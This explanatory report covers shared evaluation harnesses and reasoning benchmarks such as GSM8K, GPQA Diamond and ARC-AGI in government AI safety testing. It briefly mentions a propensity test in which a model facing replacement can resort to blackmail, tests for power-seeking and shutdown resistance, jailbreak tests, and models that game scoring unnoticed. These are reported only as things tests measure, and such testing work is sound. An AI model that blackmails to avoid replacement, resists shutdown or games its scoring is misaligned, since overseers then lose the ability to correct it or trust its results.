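# Standardised evaluation harnesses for reasoning benchmarks in government AI safety testing

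## What an evaluation harness does and what reasoning benchmarks test

An evaluation harness is software that puts test questions to an AI model, scores the answers and keeps a record of the run. The questions come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or problems with a rule for scoring answers. Two teams that use the same benchmark, harness and settings are running the same test, which is largely why governments that test advanced AI models for safety share this kind of software. Some of the benchmarks they run are reasoning benchmarks, whose problems need several steps of inference, as in mathematics, science or abstract puzzles.

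A few public bodies do much of this work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests advanced models for the British government. It develops Inspect, an open-source harness, with Meridian Labs. Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to its documentation. Singapore also has an AI Safety Institute, and the country's AI Verify Foundation has its own harness, Moonshot.

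The American body has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025, NIST (2025) set out Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 then led federal agencies to adopt the term "super intelligence"; NASA cites the order in its updated version of Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name appears in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request of 24 November for comments on draft guidance, though NIST's list of updates still has older work under CAISI. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers, assesses American and foreign systems,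 and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

Britain, the United States and Singapore belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the network's guide for outside testers, uses "evaluation framework" for a harness and "evaluation" for what most people would call a benchmark. In Inspect, an item is called a "sample".

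### One word problem, from dataset to log

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems that people wrote for it. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The task is to work out how much she makes a day.

The dataset stores the problem as a short record. EvalScope, another evaluation harness, displays it with a target answer of 18 and a worked solution: 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs to sell, and 9 × 2 = 18 dollars. The harness sends the model only the question.

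The harness combines the question with instructions and worked examples to form the prompt it sends to the model. In Inspect, the solver is the part of a test that determines how the model receives an item and works on it. For GSM8K, the solver wraps the question in a template. The template in Inspect Evals' *GSM8K* opens with an instruction to solve the problem step by step. After the question, it reminds the model to put the answer on its own line, preceded by "ANSWER:". By default, the harness also supplies ten other problems as worked examples.

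Suppose the model replies with a few lines of arithmetic and finishes with "ANSWER: 18". The whole reply is the model's output. The scorer, which turns an output into a mark, extracts the final answer and compares it with the target. The two match exactly, so the item counts as correct. A model that leaves out the eggs Janet eats for breakfast calculates 12 × 2 = 24, and its answer is marked incorrect.

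A model can also be marked wrong when its arithmetic is correct. UK AISI's *Tutorial* includes a scorer for competition mathematics that searches the output for the "ANSWER" line. If the line is missing, the scorer marks the item incorrect and adds the explanation "No answer". Conversely, Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning, and a scorer that checks only the number will mark these correct.

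The harness repeats the procedure for the rest of the test set, which has 1,319 items in GSM8K according to EvalScope, then reports accuracy, the share of items the model got right, and writes a log. Inspect's logs can be converted into two tables. One has a row per item, with the input, target, score and timing, and the other has a row per run, with the model, configuration and headline result. Anyone who doubts the headline result can open the log and read what the model wrote for individual items.

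EvalScope tests the same problem slightly differently. By default, it gives the model four worked examples instead of ten, and its template requires the final answer to be inside a typesetting command that draws a box. Both runs would be called GSM8K. Whether these differences change the score depends on the model, but someone who sees only the two percentages won't know that the tests differed.

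### The other kind of harness

In 2026, people who build AI agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, also use "harness" to mean the program that gives the model those tools, such as a command line or a file editor. Claude Code and Codex CLI, two programs for writing software, are harnesses in this sense. The International Network uses "scaffold" for the framework that manages an agent's calls, tools and context.

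An agent harness helps a model carry out a task, while an evaluation harness measures how well the task was done. An agent harness can run inside an evaluation harness. In Inspect, for example, Claude Code can serve as the solver, replacing the single model call used in a plain test. The evaluation harness still supplies the items, scores the results and keeps the log. But the score then reflects both the model and the agent harness, and the same model might have scored higher with a different agent harness. The duck problem doesn't need an agent harness, because a single call to the model is enough.

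### Five families of reasoning benchmark

GSM8K is an example of the simplest family, word problems. Its items take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and Cobbe and colleagues judged that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. When they trained a small version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to give the final answer without first writing out a solution, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. The score still depends only on the final number.

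Competition mathematics is harder but almost as easy to mark. UK AISI's *Inspect Evals*, a collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, includes the 2024 and 2025 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) for high-school students. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the scorer again compares two numbers, and a lucky guess is very unlikely. Other competition sets have algebraic answers, which can't be marked by simply comparing text because equivalent expressions, such as 2x + 3 and 3 + 2x, can be written differently. The scorer in UK AISI's tutorial uses a second language model to decide whether the two expressions are equivalent, so the mark depends on that model's judgement.

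GPQA Diamond consists of expert questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. The full GPQA set has 448 questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the relevant field answered 34% of them correctly, despite spending more than half an hour on average with unrestricted web access. Experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field got 65% right. Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. The scorer checks the letter the model chose. Blind guessing would score 25%, so the 39% GPT-4 scored when the benchmark came out was much less impressive than 39% on the AIME would have been.

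*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests breadth with 2,500 questions, some with images, collected from specialists in dozens of subjects. Some questions are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short answer that matches the reference exactly. The organisers kept back a further private set to check whether models had overfitted to the public one. They first tried each question on the leading models of the time and rejected it if the models could answer it, so the low initial scores were partly a result of how they chose the questions. They also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. Every model they tested had a calibration error above 70%, and most answers were wrong but given with high confidence.

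ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, requires no specialist knowledge. Its puzzles use coloured grids, in the format that researcher François Chollet devised in 2019 for the original ARC-AGI. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the test-taker typically sees two to five pairs of grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid of up to 30 by 30 cells. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people need about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 for one from the original set. The model must produce the correct output grid and gets two attempts, a rule that *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes for the original benchmark. The second attempt can raise a score, so ARC-AGI percentages are not strictly comparable with those from single-attempt tests.

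How much these five benchmarks have in common is debatable. The Inspect Evals catalogue lists GSM8K and the AIME under "Mathematics", and GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam under "Knowledge". Its "Reasoning" category covers skills such as everyday common sense and reading comprehension. This classification is defensible because a chemist who fails a GPQA question may have reasoned well but not known a fact. ARC-AGI tries to rule out missing knowledge as a cause of failure by relying only on concepts such as counting, basic geometry and the persistence of objects.

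### Reasoning models and reasoning effort

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem before answering. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and a reasoning model first produces reasoning tokens, in which it can break the problem down and try more than one approach. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives the usual range as a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens, depending on the problem. OpenAI does not show customers the raw reasoning, but it charges for it and can provide a summary.

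Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, credits OpenAI's o1 with making reasoning models popular. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, along with details of how to train such a model. In this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Most reasoning benchmarks also consist of problems with one checkable answer, so these models have been trained extensively on similar problems.

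The reasoning effort setting controls how much of this work a model does before it answers. Higher effort generally gives better answers, most noticeably in fields such as advanced mathematics, but is slower and more expensive. Inspect accepts seven levels ("none", "minimal", "low", "medium", "high", "xhigh" and "max") and converts them to the settings each developer's system accepts, though the conversion is inexact in places. According to UK AISI's *Reasoning* page, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra always reasons and returns an error if set to "none", while reasoning in Mistral's reasoning models can only be switched on or off.

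Developers set different defaults for reasoning effort, so a tester who runs each model at its default setting compares them at different levels of effort. The default is medium for GPT-6 Sol, high for Claude Fable 5 and max for the Chinese model GLM-5.3.

Reasoning tokens also count towards the limit that a tester sets on the length of a reply, so a model can reach the limit before it has written any visible answer. OpenAI recommends setting aside at least 25,000 tokens to begin with. With a lower limit, the scorer may receive an empty reply to a question on which the model was making good progress.

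### Capability, propensity and safeguards

All five benchmarks above test capability, which is what a model can do. The International Network separates capability tests from propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and from safeguard tests, which test the protections developers add to stop people getting harmful information or actions out of a model.

The Inspect Evals catalogue has examples of both. In one propensity test, the model plays an assistant at a fictional company, learns that it faces replacement, and has an opportunity to use blackmail. Leading models are able to write a threatening email, so the test measures whether the model does so and how often. It has no answer key like GSM8K's. A related test for tendencies such as seeking power or resisting shutdown uses a language model to grade each response against a written rubric.

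Safeguard tests examine a model from the perspective of someone trying to misuse it. One test in the catalogue measures how vulnerable a model is to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its refusals. Because a model should not simply refuse everything, another test uses 250 harmless prompts that it should answer and 200 unsafe ones that it should refuse in most settings.

A test's label does not always reliably show which kind of test it is. The catalogue lists under "Safeguards" a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. A model scores well by knowing the answers, as on GPQA, so this is a capability test, but a high score is concerning because it suggests the model has hazardous knowledge.

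## Why governments share testing software

Shared test software is older than the government institutes that now use it. By 2021, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had released its lm-evaluation-harness, a program for running many published benchmarks on many language models. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) followed in 2022, and researchers at Stanford University used it to run the same tests on models from different developers under the same conditions. People mainly used both tools to compare models. Government testers also had to test agents and contain anything dangerous those agents did.

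UK AISI released Inspect in May 2024 as open-source software, so anyone can read, use and change the code. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the aim was a consistent approach to safety testing around the world. Singapore's Moonshot came out the same year. In November 2024, UK AISI, the London organisation Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute jointly launched Inspect Evals, a collection of tests. Inspect's creator, Allaire, explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that separate organisations had been writing their own private versions of benchmarks, which duplicated work and left the code without outside review. The collection began with dozens of tests, had more than 90 by September 2025 and now has over 200.

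A new testing team may need more than a harness. In June 2026, *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* announced a guide to the equipment UK AISI uses, with links to the code where it is open. The playbook has five layers. Evaluate is the harness. Isolate confines the code that runs during a test, with stronger containment for riskier work. Connect handles calls to the companies that serve the models, so that an organisation can audit the calls and control their cost. Run is the researcher's working environment, including the machine, data and computing power. Scale provides supercomputer capacity for hosting the largest open-weight models, which anyone can download. A team can run GSM8K on a commercial model with just the harness and an account with the developer, but it needs much of the other equipment to test an agent that tries to break into a practice server.

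### Who has adopted Inspect

METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, used to run its tests on its own platform. *Vivaria*, the platform's documentation, now recommends Inspect for new projects, and METR is moving its own work to Inspect. Mischa Spiegelmock of METR told UK AISI that Inspect is "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. METR has built a cloud platform on top of Inspect for larger and more complex tests.

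Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, published its reasons for and against switching to Inspect in *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. It had already run tens of thousands of items on its own small harness. It expected to lose some control over design and to wait longer for new features, and it thought that moving its existing tests might take weeks and introduce new bugs. But it had found it "quite painful" to rewrite its tests for the harnesses its partners used. After a three-month trial it chose Inspect, partly because the developers often answered complex questions within hours.

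UK AISI now quotes Apollo Research as having switched to Inspect for "features which would take us months to build ourselves", namely secure sandboxes for agents and tools for looking inside models. In the original post, Apollo was describing features it expected Inspect to add. The quotation is good evidence that Apollo was confident in Inspect's developers, but it doesn't show that Apollo had already saved months of work.

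CAISI also uses Inspect Evals, as does the research organisation RAND, according to Arcadia Impact's 2025 funding proposal. In a statement for the proposal, Michael Schmatz of UK AISI said that CAISI had based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on the public version in Inspect Evals. Other UK AISI staff praised how easy it was to run many tests on consistent infrastructure. Arcadia Impact collected these statements to support its funding request, and none includes a figure for the time saved.

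UK AISI also reports that other government institutions have adopted Inspect and its sandboxing tools, though it doesn't name them. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, requires any test added to the institute's own autonomous systems suite to be built in Inspect.

### What governments gain by sharing

Sharing saves the most work when a team is setting up a test. Without shared code, every institute that wanted to use GPQA would have to write its own program to load the questions, call the model, handle failed calls and mark the answers. Inspect Evals provides that program, so a tester can run GPQA with one command.

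Sharing the software saves less work once a test is running. Drawing on eight months of maintaining Inspect Evals, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) found in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* that organisations still wasted computing power reproducing one another's results, and proposed a common database of trusted logs. Users also repeated one another's checks. In September 2025, six people at UK AISI and two at CAISI sent Arcadia Impact detailed feedback on the collection. One problem it identified from this feedback was that users didn't trust some of the tests enough to skip their own quality checks.

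Members of the International Network recommend harnesses such as Inspect and Moonshot partly because they reduce errors in custom code. For example, if a model provider's server fails halfway through a run, a homemade harness might count the missing replies as wrong answers, which lowers the score for a reason unrelated to the model. Developers of a shared harness need to fix that problem only once. But the users who wrote to Arcadia Impact had also found faults in shared tests, including crashes, badly configured tools and models that gamed the scoring without anyone noticing. The last two are harder to notice than a crash because the test still produces a plausible score.

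Common software also makes results easier for outsiders to check, provided they can get the test, its exact version and the settings. The Network's members agree that testers should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. How much to publish is less settled. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would hold back material such as datasets on chemical and biological weapons. There is little reason for such secrecy with a public set of maths problems, so reasoning benchmarks are among the easiest government tests to make public.

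When countries test a model together, as Britain and the United States did in 2024, they can use a shared harness to avoid the rewriting that Apollo complained about. They still have to agree on settings such as reasoning effort.

Governments also want figures that don't come from the companies selling the models. Running the tests themselves only partly achieves this, because the developer of a closed model still controls access to it and, as Allaire noted, engineers from leading AI companies have contributed to Inspect's code. The International Network advises testers to compare their early results with the developer's published scores, because a large gap may mean that a provider is serving a degraded version of the model. This is a sensible check for faults, but it would undermine the tester's independence if the tester looked for faults only when a score was lower than the developer's.

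Shared software also benefits third-party evaluators, which test models for businesses and governments. The Network expects demand for them to grow, and wrote its guide for them. Free software lowers their startup costs, and UK AISI suggests that an organisation could use the playbook's five layers as the plan for a whole testing platform. Model calls and skilled staff still cost money, and the Network hasn't settled which of its recommendations a small evaluator should put first. France's institute suggests working out what decision the test will inform and which results would change it, then starting with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

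### The standing of the official guidance

The main American document is NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models. CAISI released the first draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. It is voluntary, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its main readers as technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI.

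NIST doesn't appear to have finalised the January draft. The Network's guide still linked to the draft in July, and NIST's list of the center's news didn't include a final version in early December. That list is weak evidence, because it also omits the January draft. The center, now called CAISSI, has moved on to its next draft, NIST SP 2400-801, which covers uplift, or how much an AI system improves people's ability to carry out a task. NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027.

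Voluntary guidance can still influence buyers. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, to support AI evaluation during procurement. A company that wants government customers may therefore have a reason to follow NIST's methods.

The Network's consensus on testing practices, published in February 2026, grew out of a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agreed that testers should decide what they are measuring before they begin, check their results for faults, for example by reading transcripts, and include estimates of uncertainty. The members couldn't agree on how flexible a standard report template should be.

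The American account, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), published on 13 February, calls the consensus "preliminary". CAISI's political reasons for taking part, also given there, include promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. UK AISI's version refers to trust and shared understanding. The two governments evidently agree on how to run a test, though their reasons for doing so differ somewhat.

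The Network completed its guide, a longer best-practice document, in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. It builds on NIST AI 800-2 and adds advice for third-party evaluators, particularly on capability elicitation (adjusting prompts, settings and tools so that a test shows what a model can do). The guide is also only advisory, and it names Inspect and Moonshot as examples of suitable software but leaves the choice to the evaluator.

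Companies can choose whether to sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Those that sign can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act, which bind them whether or not they sign. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, but it doesn't name a harness.

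Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter is more specific. According to the International Network's summary, it requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result reflects what the test was meant to measure rather than a fault in the test. External validity means that the result holds outside the test, and reproducibility means that others can obtain it again. A harness that records every setting and reply helps most with reproducibility. It can also expose some faults in a test, such as a scorer that misreads answers, but it can't show that a model with a high AIME score will reason well in a laboratory or a bank.

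### The risk of a monoculture

Abbas and colleagues ran a common collection, so they had good reason to favour one, but they warned that a central repository could become a single point of failure. It could also create a monoculture, in which everyone runs the same tests and misses the same abilities, and any error in its code could spread to all its users.

Suppose the shared scorer for GSM8K couldn't parse commas in numbers, and marked "1,200" wrong when the target was 1200. Institutes in three countries might then report the same low score for a model that writes numbers with commas. Their agreement would look like confirmation, although all three had repeated one mistake. If each institute had written its own scorer, one might well have got a different result, and somebody would have asked why.

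Faults can also come from the outside software that the tests depend on. Arcadia Impact reported that some evaluations stopped working when a package from the AI company Hugging Face moved to version 4.0.0, and that such changes can also make a test behave differently without anyone noticing.

A common toolset may also narrow what governments test. A benchmark already in the collection takes minutes to start, while a new one may take weeks to build, so a busy team will tend to run the existing ones. The International Network describes a similar pressure from automation, which favours abilities that a machine can easily mark. A program can check a maths answer instantly, but judging whether a research plan is sound may take an expert. Because that pressure would exist even if every government had its own harness, it is a stronger reason to add other kinds of test than to stop sharing software.

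One reply to the monoculture objection is that governments can share a harness without sharing every test. Inspect keeps the dataset, solver and scorer separate, so an institute can write its own scorer and use the rest unchanged. A fault in the public scorer then wouldn't affect that institute's results. A fault in Inspect's own code, such as the part that passes reasoning settings to the model, would still affect every institute that uses it.

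Defenders can also point out that more people look at shared code, and that one correction helps everyone who uses it. The maintainers of Inspect Evals run leading models on part of each new test and investigate if the score differs from the original by more than 5%. Abbas and colleagues acknowledged that this check has limits. To save money, contributors often ran only 10–20% of the items or stopped after spending $100. Differences were fairly common because the original researchers hadn't published their exact settings. Some of the original code also had bugs, and a new version that matches a faulty original may have copied its bugs.

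The best protection against a shared mistake is a second measurement that uses different code and different questions. Governments have kept some of that variety. Singapore has Moonshot, and *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST launched a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. It grades models on data that NIST keeps private. Participation is voluntary, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the first phase accepts only a few outside models and tasks. NIST warned against reading too much into the early results, so for now the programme can offer only a limited check on other evaluators' scores.

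### Who maintains the tests

The reliability of shared code depends on the people who maintain it, and in 2025 there were very few of them. Arcadia Impact had managed Inspect Evals under contract to UK AISI since January of that year. It asked for funding for three full-time-equivalent staff and received enough for 1.2, down from 1.5. At that level, it expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer bug reports and review changes promptly. By then, institutes were using tests from Inspect Evals to examine models before release.

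Arcadia Impact asked for $50,000 on the funding site Manifund, and individual grant-makers covered it. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, gave $10,000 and thought a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or even millions.

Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains Inspect Evals and has restricted who can change it. According to the project's description for version 0.30.0, which UK AISI released on 23 November 2026, only contributors whom the maintainers have approved in advance can make code changes. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload the relevant logs. Under Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, corrections to existing tests are still welcome, and contributors should give a test a new version number if a change could affect its results. The maintainers no longer accept code for new tests.

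Developers can add new tests to a register instead. The code stays in the developer's own repository, and the register points to one fixed version of it, so later changes can't alter the test unnoticed. Software checks that the link works, and Anthropic's model Claude checks the code against its description and looks for security risks. Tests once had to follow the project's guidelines on validity and scoring, but these are now optional. Inspect Evals plans to show how far each test follows them and let users decide how much that matters.

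The register makes a monoculture less likely because authors can add tests without going through a small central team. It also leaves more of the checking to users. A small institute that picks a reasoning test from the register may have to test the scorer on its own, the kind of work it hoped to avoid by using shared software.

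## Choosing a reasoning benchmark

Inspect Evals offers many ready-to-run tests, but official guidance is to define the purpose of an evaluation before choosing one. As Smith reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI* (2026), the draft of NIST AI 800-2 tells evaluators to begin by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the result. The International Network's *Best Practice* guide also puts the purpose first.

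A government institute deciding whether a new model needs weeks of testing by specialist chemists and biologists might consider using GPQA Diamond to measure the model's graduate-level scientific reasoning. The test is cheap to run, and the institute could compare its results with those of another government body, NIST, which used scores from 22 leading models in NIST AI 800-3, a report on statistical methods. The Network accepts low cost and earlier results as reasons for choosing a test, but lists them last.

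### From the decision to the construct

If the institute sends a weak model to its specialists, they lose some time, but if it fails to send a strong one, nobody examines that model closely. The institute therefore wants to know the best a model can do, and it can tolerate some false alarms.

An agency choosing a model to assist its own chemists would care more about everyday performance. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that accuracy alone is too narrow a measure for such purposes. If an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks fails on the same 30% every time, its users can learn which tasks not to give it, but they can't if it fails on different tasks in each run. The Princeton researchers found that accuracy rose steadily across 14 leading models, while reliability improved only marginally.

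Next, the institute has to define its construct, the ability or property it wants to measure. The Network's example is the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. That doesn't quite fit the institute's purpose, because a model can answer such a question by recalling a fact. The institute might instead choose "working out the answer to an unfamiliar problem from knowledge that a graduate student would have", and note that this excludes designing experiments. The guide also advises measuring the parts of a construct separately, which here would mean checking whether the model can recall the relevant facts before testing whether it can reason with them.

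Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability a test is meant to measure. A test can lack it even if it returns the same score every time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of evidence for construct validity. One is coverage. GPQA Diamond samples three sciences, and all its questions are multiple choice, unlike real research problems. Another is correlation with other tests. Models that do well on GPQA should also do well on other hard science tests, and this correlation should be stronger than the correlation with tests of something else, such as factual recall. The institute could also check whether GPQA scores predict later performance on real scientific work.

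Under the NIST draft, evaluators should record whether a benchmark measures the construct directly or by proxy. GPQA Diamond measures question-answering directly and scientific reasoning by proxy, and it is a more distant proxy for the harm a model could do in chemistry. DualChem is a closer proxy for that harm. The company Scale released it in October to help government agencies determine the risk from AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

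### What 445 benchmarks had in common

An institute that borrows a benchmark depends on how carefully the benchmark's designers thought about the construct it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how careful designers usually are. The review began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed the remaining articles, kept the 445 that introduced a benchmark, and coded each one on 21 questions.

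Of the benchmarks reviewed, 18.5% tested reasoning. Most articles (78.2%) defined what their benchmarks tested, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity, and 32.4% compared models with people. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3%, every item came from whatever data was easy to get, and in another 27.0%, some items did.

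Bean and colleagues use the AIME to illustrate the risks of convenient data. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A benchmark that reuses those problems won't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

The review measures what authors wrote, and a benchmark may be valid even if its authors never argued that it was. The coding also involved judgement. When two reviewers read the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Even if the true share of articles with evidence of validity were ten percentage points higher, the institute couldn't assume that someone else had checked a benchmark's validity.

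### GPQA Diamond's difficulty and baselines

The Network warns that a test that is too easy or too hard is no use for comparing models. On a four-option test, guessing narrows the useful range of scores. A model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average. GPT-4's 39% is what a model would score if it knew about 19% of the answers.

With only 198 questions, each is worth half a percentage point, so a gap of a point or two between models may be noise. But a few specialists could read the whole set, and the guide recommends inspecting items by hand where possible.

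Human baselines help a tester decide whether a score is good, but GPQA's are easy to misuse. The experts' 65% is for the full set, not Diamond, and it rises to 74% without the questions they later judged flawed, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports. Diamond includes only questions that the expert checkers answered correctly, so their score on it is perfect by construction. A score of 80% on Diamond therefore doesn't show that a model beats people with PhDs. To make that comparison, the institute would have to give the Diamond questions to new experts.

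### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models. In early 2025, when Phan and colleagues published Humanity's Last Exam, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2. Fable had tools for that run, so better reasoning may not account for the whole rise. The exam can still separate leading models, but only about a quarter of its range is left, and any errors in the answer key reduce that further.

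The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, but it doesn't leave models much more room to improve. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, reported a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026).

*Sanity Checks*, from May 2026, still describes GPQA Diamond as meaningfully distinguishing between the best systems. The institute should look up current scores before relying on that claim. If the leading models all score above 90%, each is fewer than 20 questions short of a perfect score.

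A saturated test still has some uses. If a model that should get nearly everything right scores 60%, the tester has probably made a mistake in the set-up, or the provider is serving a damaged version of the model. The test may also separate small, cheap models. The institute would send all the models tied at the top to its specialists anyway, so a tie isn't a problem in itself. But once every new model passes, GPQA Diamond no longer helps the institute decide how to use its specialists' time.

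### Faulty and guessable items

Errors in a benchmark's answer key limit the score a model can earn by answering correctly. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), experts rechecked GPQA Diamond and marked seven of its 198 questions as unreliable because they disagreed with the question writers. In several of these cases, one of the original checkers had also had doubts. If all seven keys are wrong, someone who answered every question correctly would score 96.5%. A model that scored 100% would have matched every disputed key, so the institute should check whether it had seen the answers before.

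Expert rechecking is slow, so researchers also look for statistical signs of errors in the answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A question looks suspicious if the stronger models agree on an answer that differs from the key. The method flagged six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it covered (3.6%), compared with 4.6% of questions across all the benchmarks analysed.

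The paper assumes that the GPQA answer keys are right and suggests that the six questions have unusually plausible wrong options, which strong models choose while weak ones guess. But the pattern would look much the same if the strong models were right and the key was wrong, so someone who knows the subject still has to read each question to tell which explanation is correct.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) had more success with flagging. On manual inspection, up to 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws. Some answer keys treated depreciation at a constant rate as a fixed loss each year. For a machine worth $100 that loses 10% a year, such a key gives $80 after two years, so a model that gives the correct answer, $81, loses the mark.

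*From Small to Large* (2026) reports an audit of medical questions that suggests how much faulty answer keys distort results. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the keys of 612 questions without seeing how twelve other models had answered, and a second review upheld 125 of its flags. Removing those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking unchanged, except for a slight gap between two DeepSeek models that had tied. Claude may make the same mistakes as the models whose answers it supported, and clinicians have not yet reviewed the flagged questions. If the finding holds up, faulty keys matter more to an institute that compares a score with a threshold or a human baseline than to one that only ranks models.

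Even an item with a correct answer key may be easy to guess. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, though not GPQA, with a tool that runs on Inspect and uses language models as judges. To find guessable items, they showed three models the answer options without the question. In their example, the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might take a shortcut and pick the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is about recycling and answer it correctly. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the apparent rate of shortcuts fell from 83% to 6% once the researchers excluded cases where a model had worked out the original question. A high score without the questions is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is broken.

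Balepur and colleagues also checked items against 19 rules that educators use for writing multiple-choice questions, such as avoiding vague terms and making wrong options plausible. When they dropped items that broke two or more rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first among ten models and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Dropping the same number of items at random moved each model by only one place. The rules are strict, though, and the researchers suspect that more than 90% of items in seven of the 12 benchmarks break at least two.

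Making an old test harder can introduce faults. MMLU-Pro, a revision of the broad academic knowledge test MMLU, adds answer options that were written by a language model and intended to be wrong. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The listed answer is "zero", but the added option "does not change" is also correct. Scores are lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but at least some of the difference comes from questions with two right answers.

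### How contamination happens and how much it matters

Contamination means that a model was exposed to test items or their answers before the test. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, which also contains public benchmarks and, on flashcard and tutoring sites, items from student exams. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) argues that training sets this large almost certainly include at least one item from a benchmark. That is a modest claim, since one item is worth half a point on GPQA Diamond. Contamination can also happen during the test. Smith reports that CAISI treats the choice to allow internet access as especially important, because a model that can search may find the answers.

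Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data, so they look for indirect signs. Balepur and colleagues searched the web for each question with its answer, and a language model judged whether the results contained the item itself, not just the same facts. They found 47% of TruthfulQA online. Human searches confirmed 86% of the items that the best version of this check flagged, but also found many it had missed. Finding an item online also doesn't prove that a developer trained on it.

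A tester can also change the numbers or wording of known problems and see whether the score drops. If the new versions are no harder, a large drop suggests the model memorised the originals.

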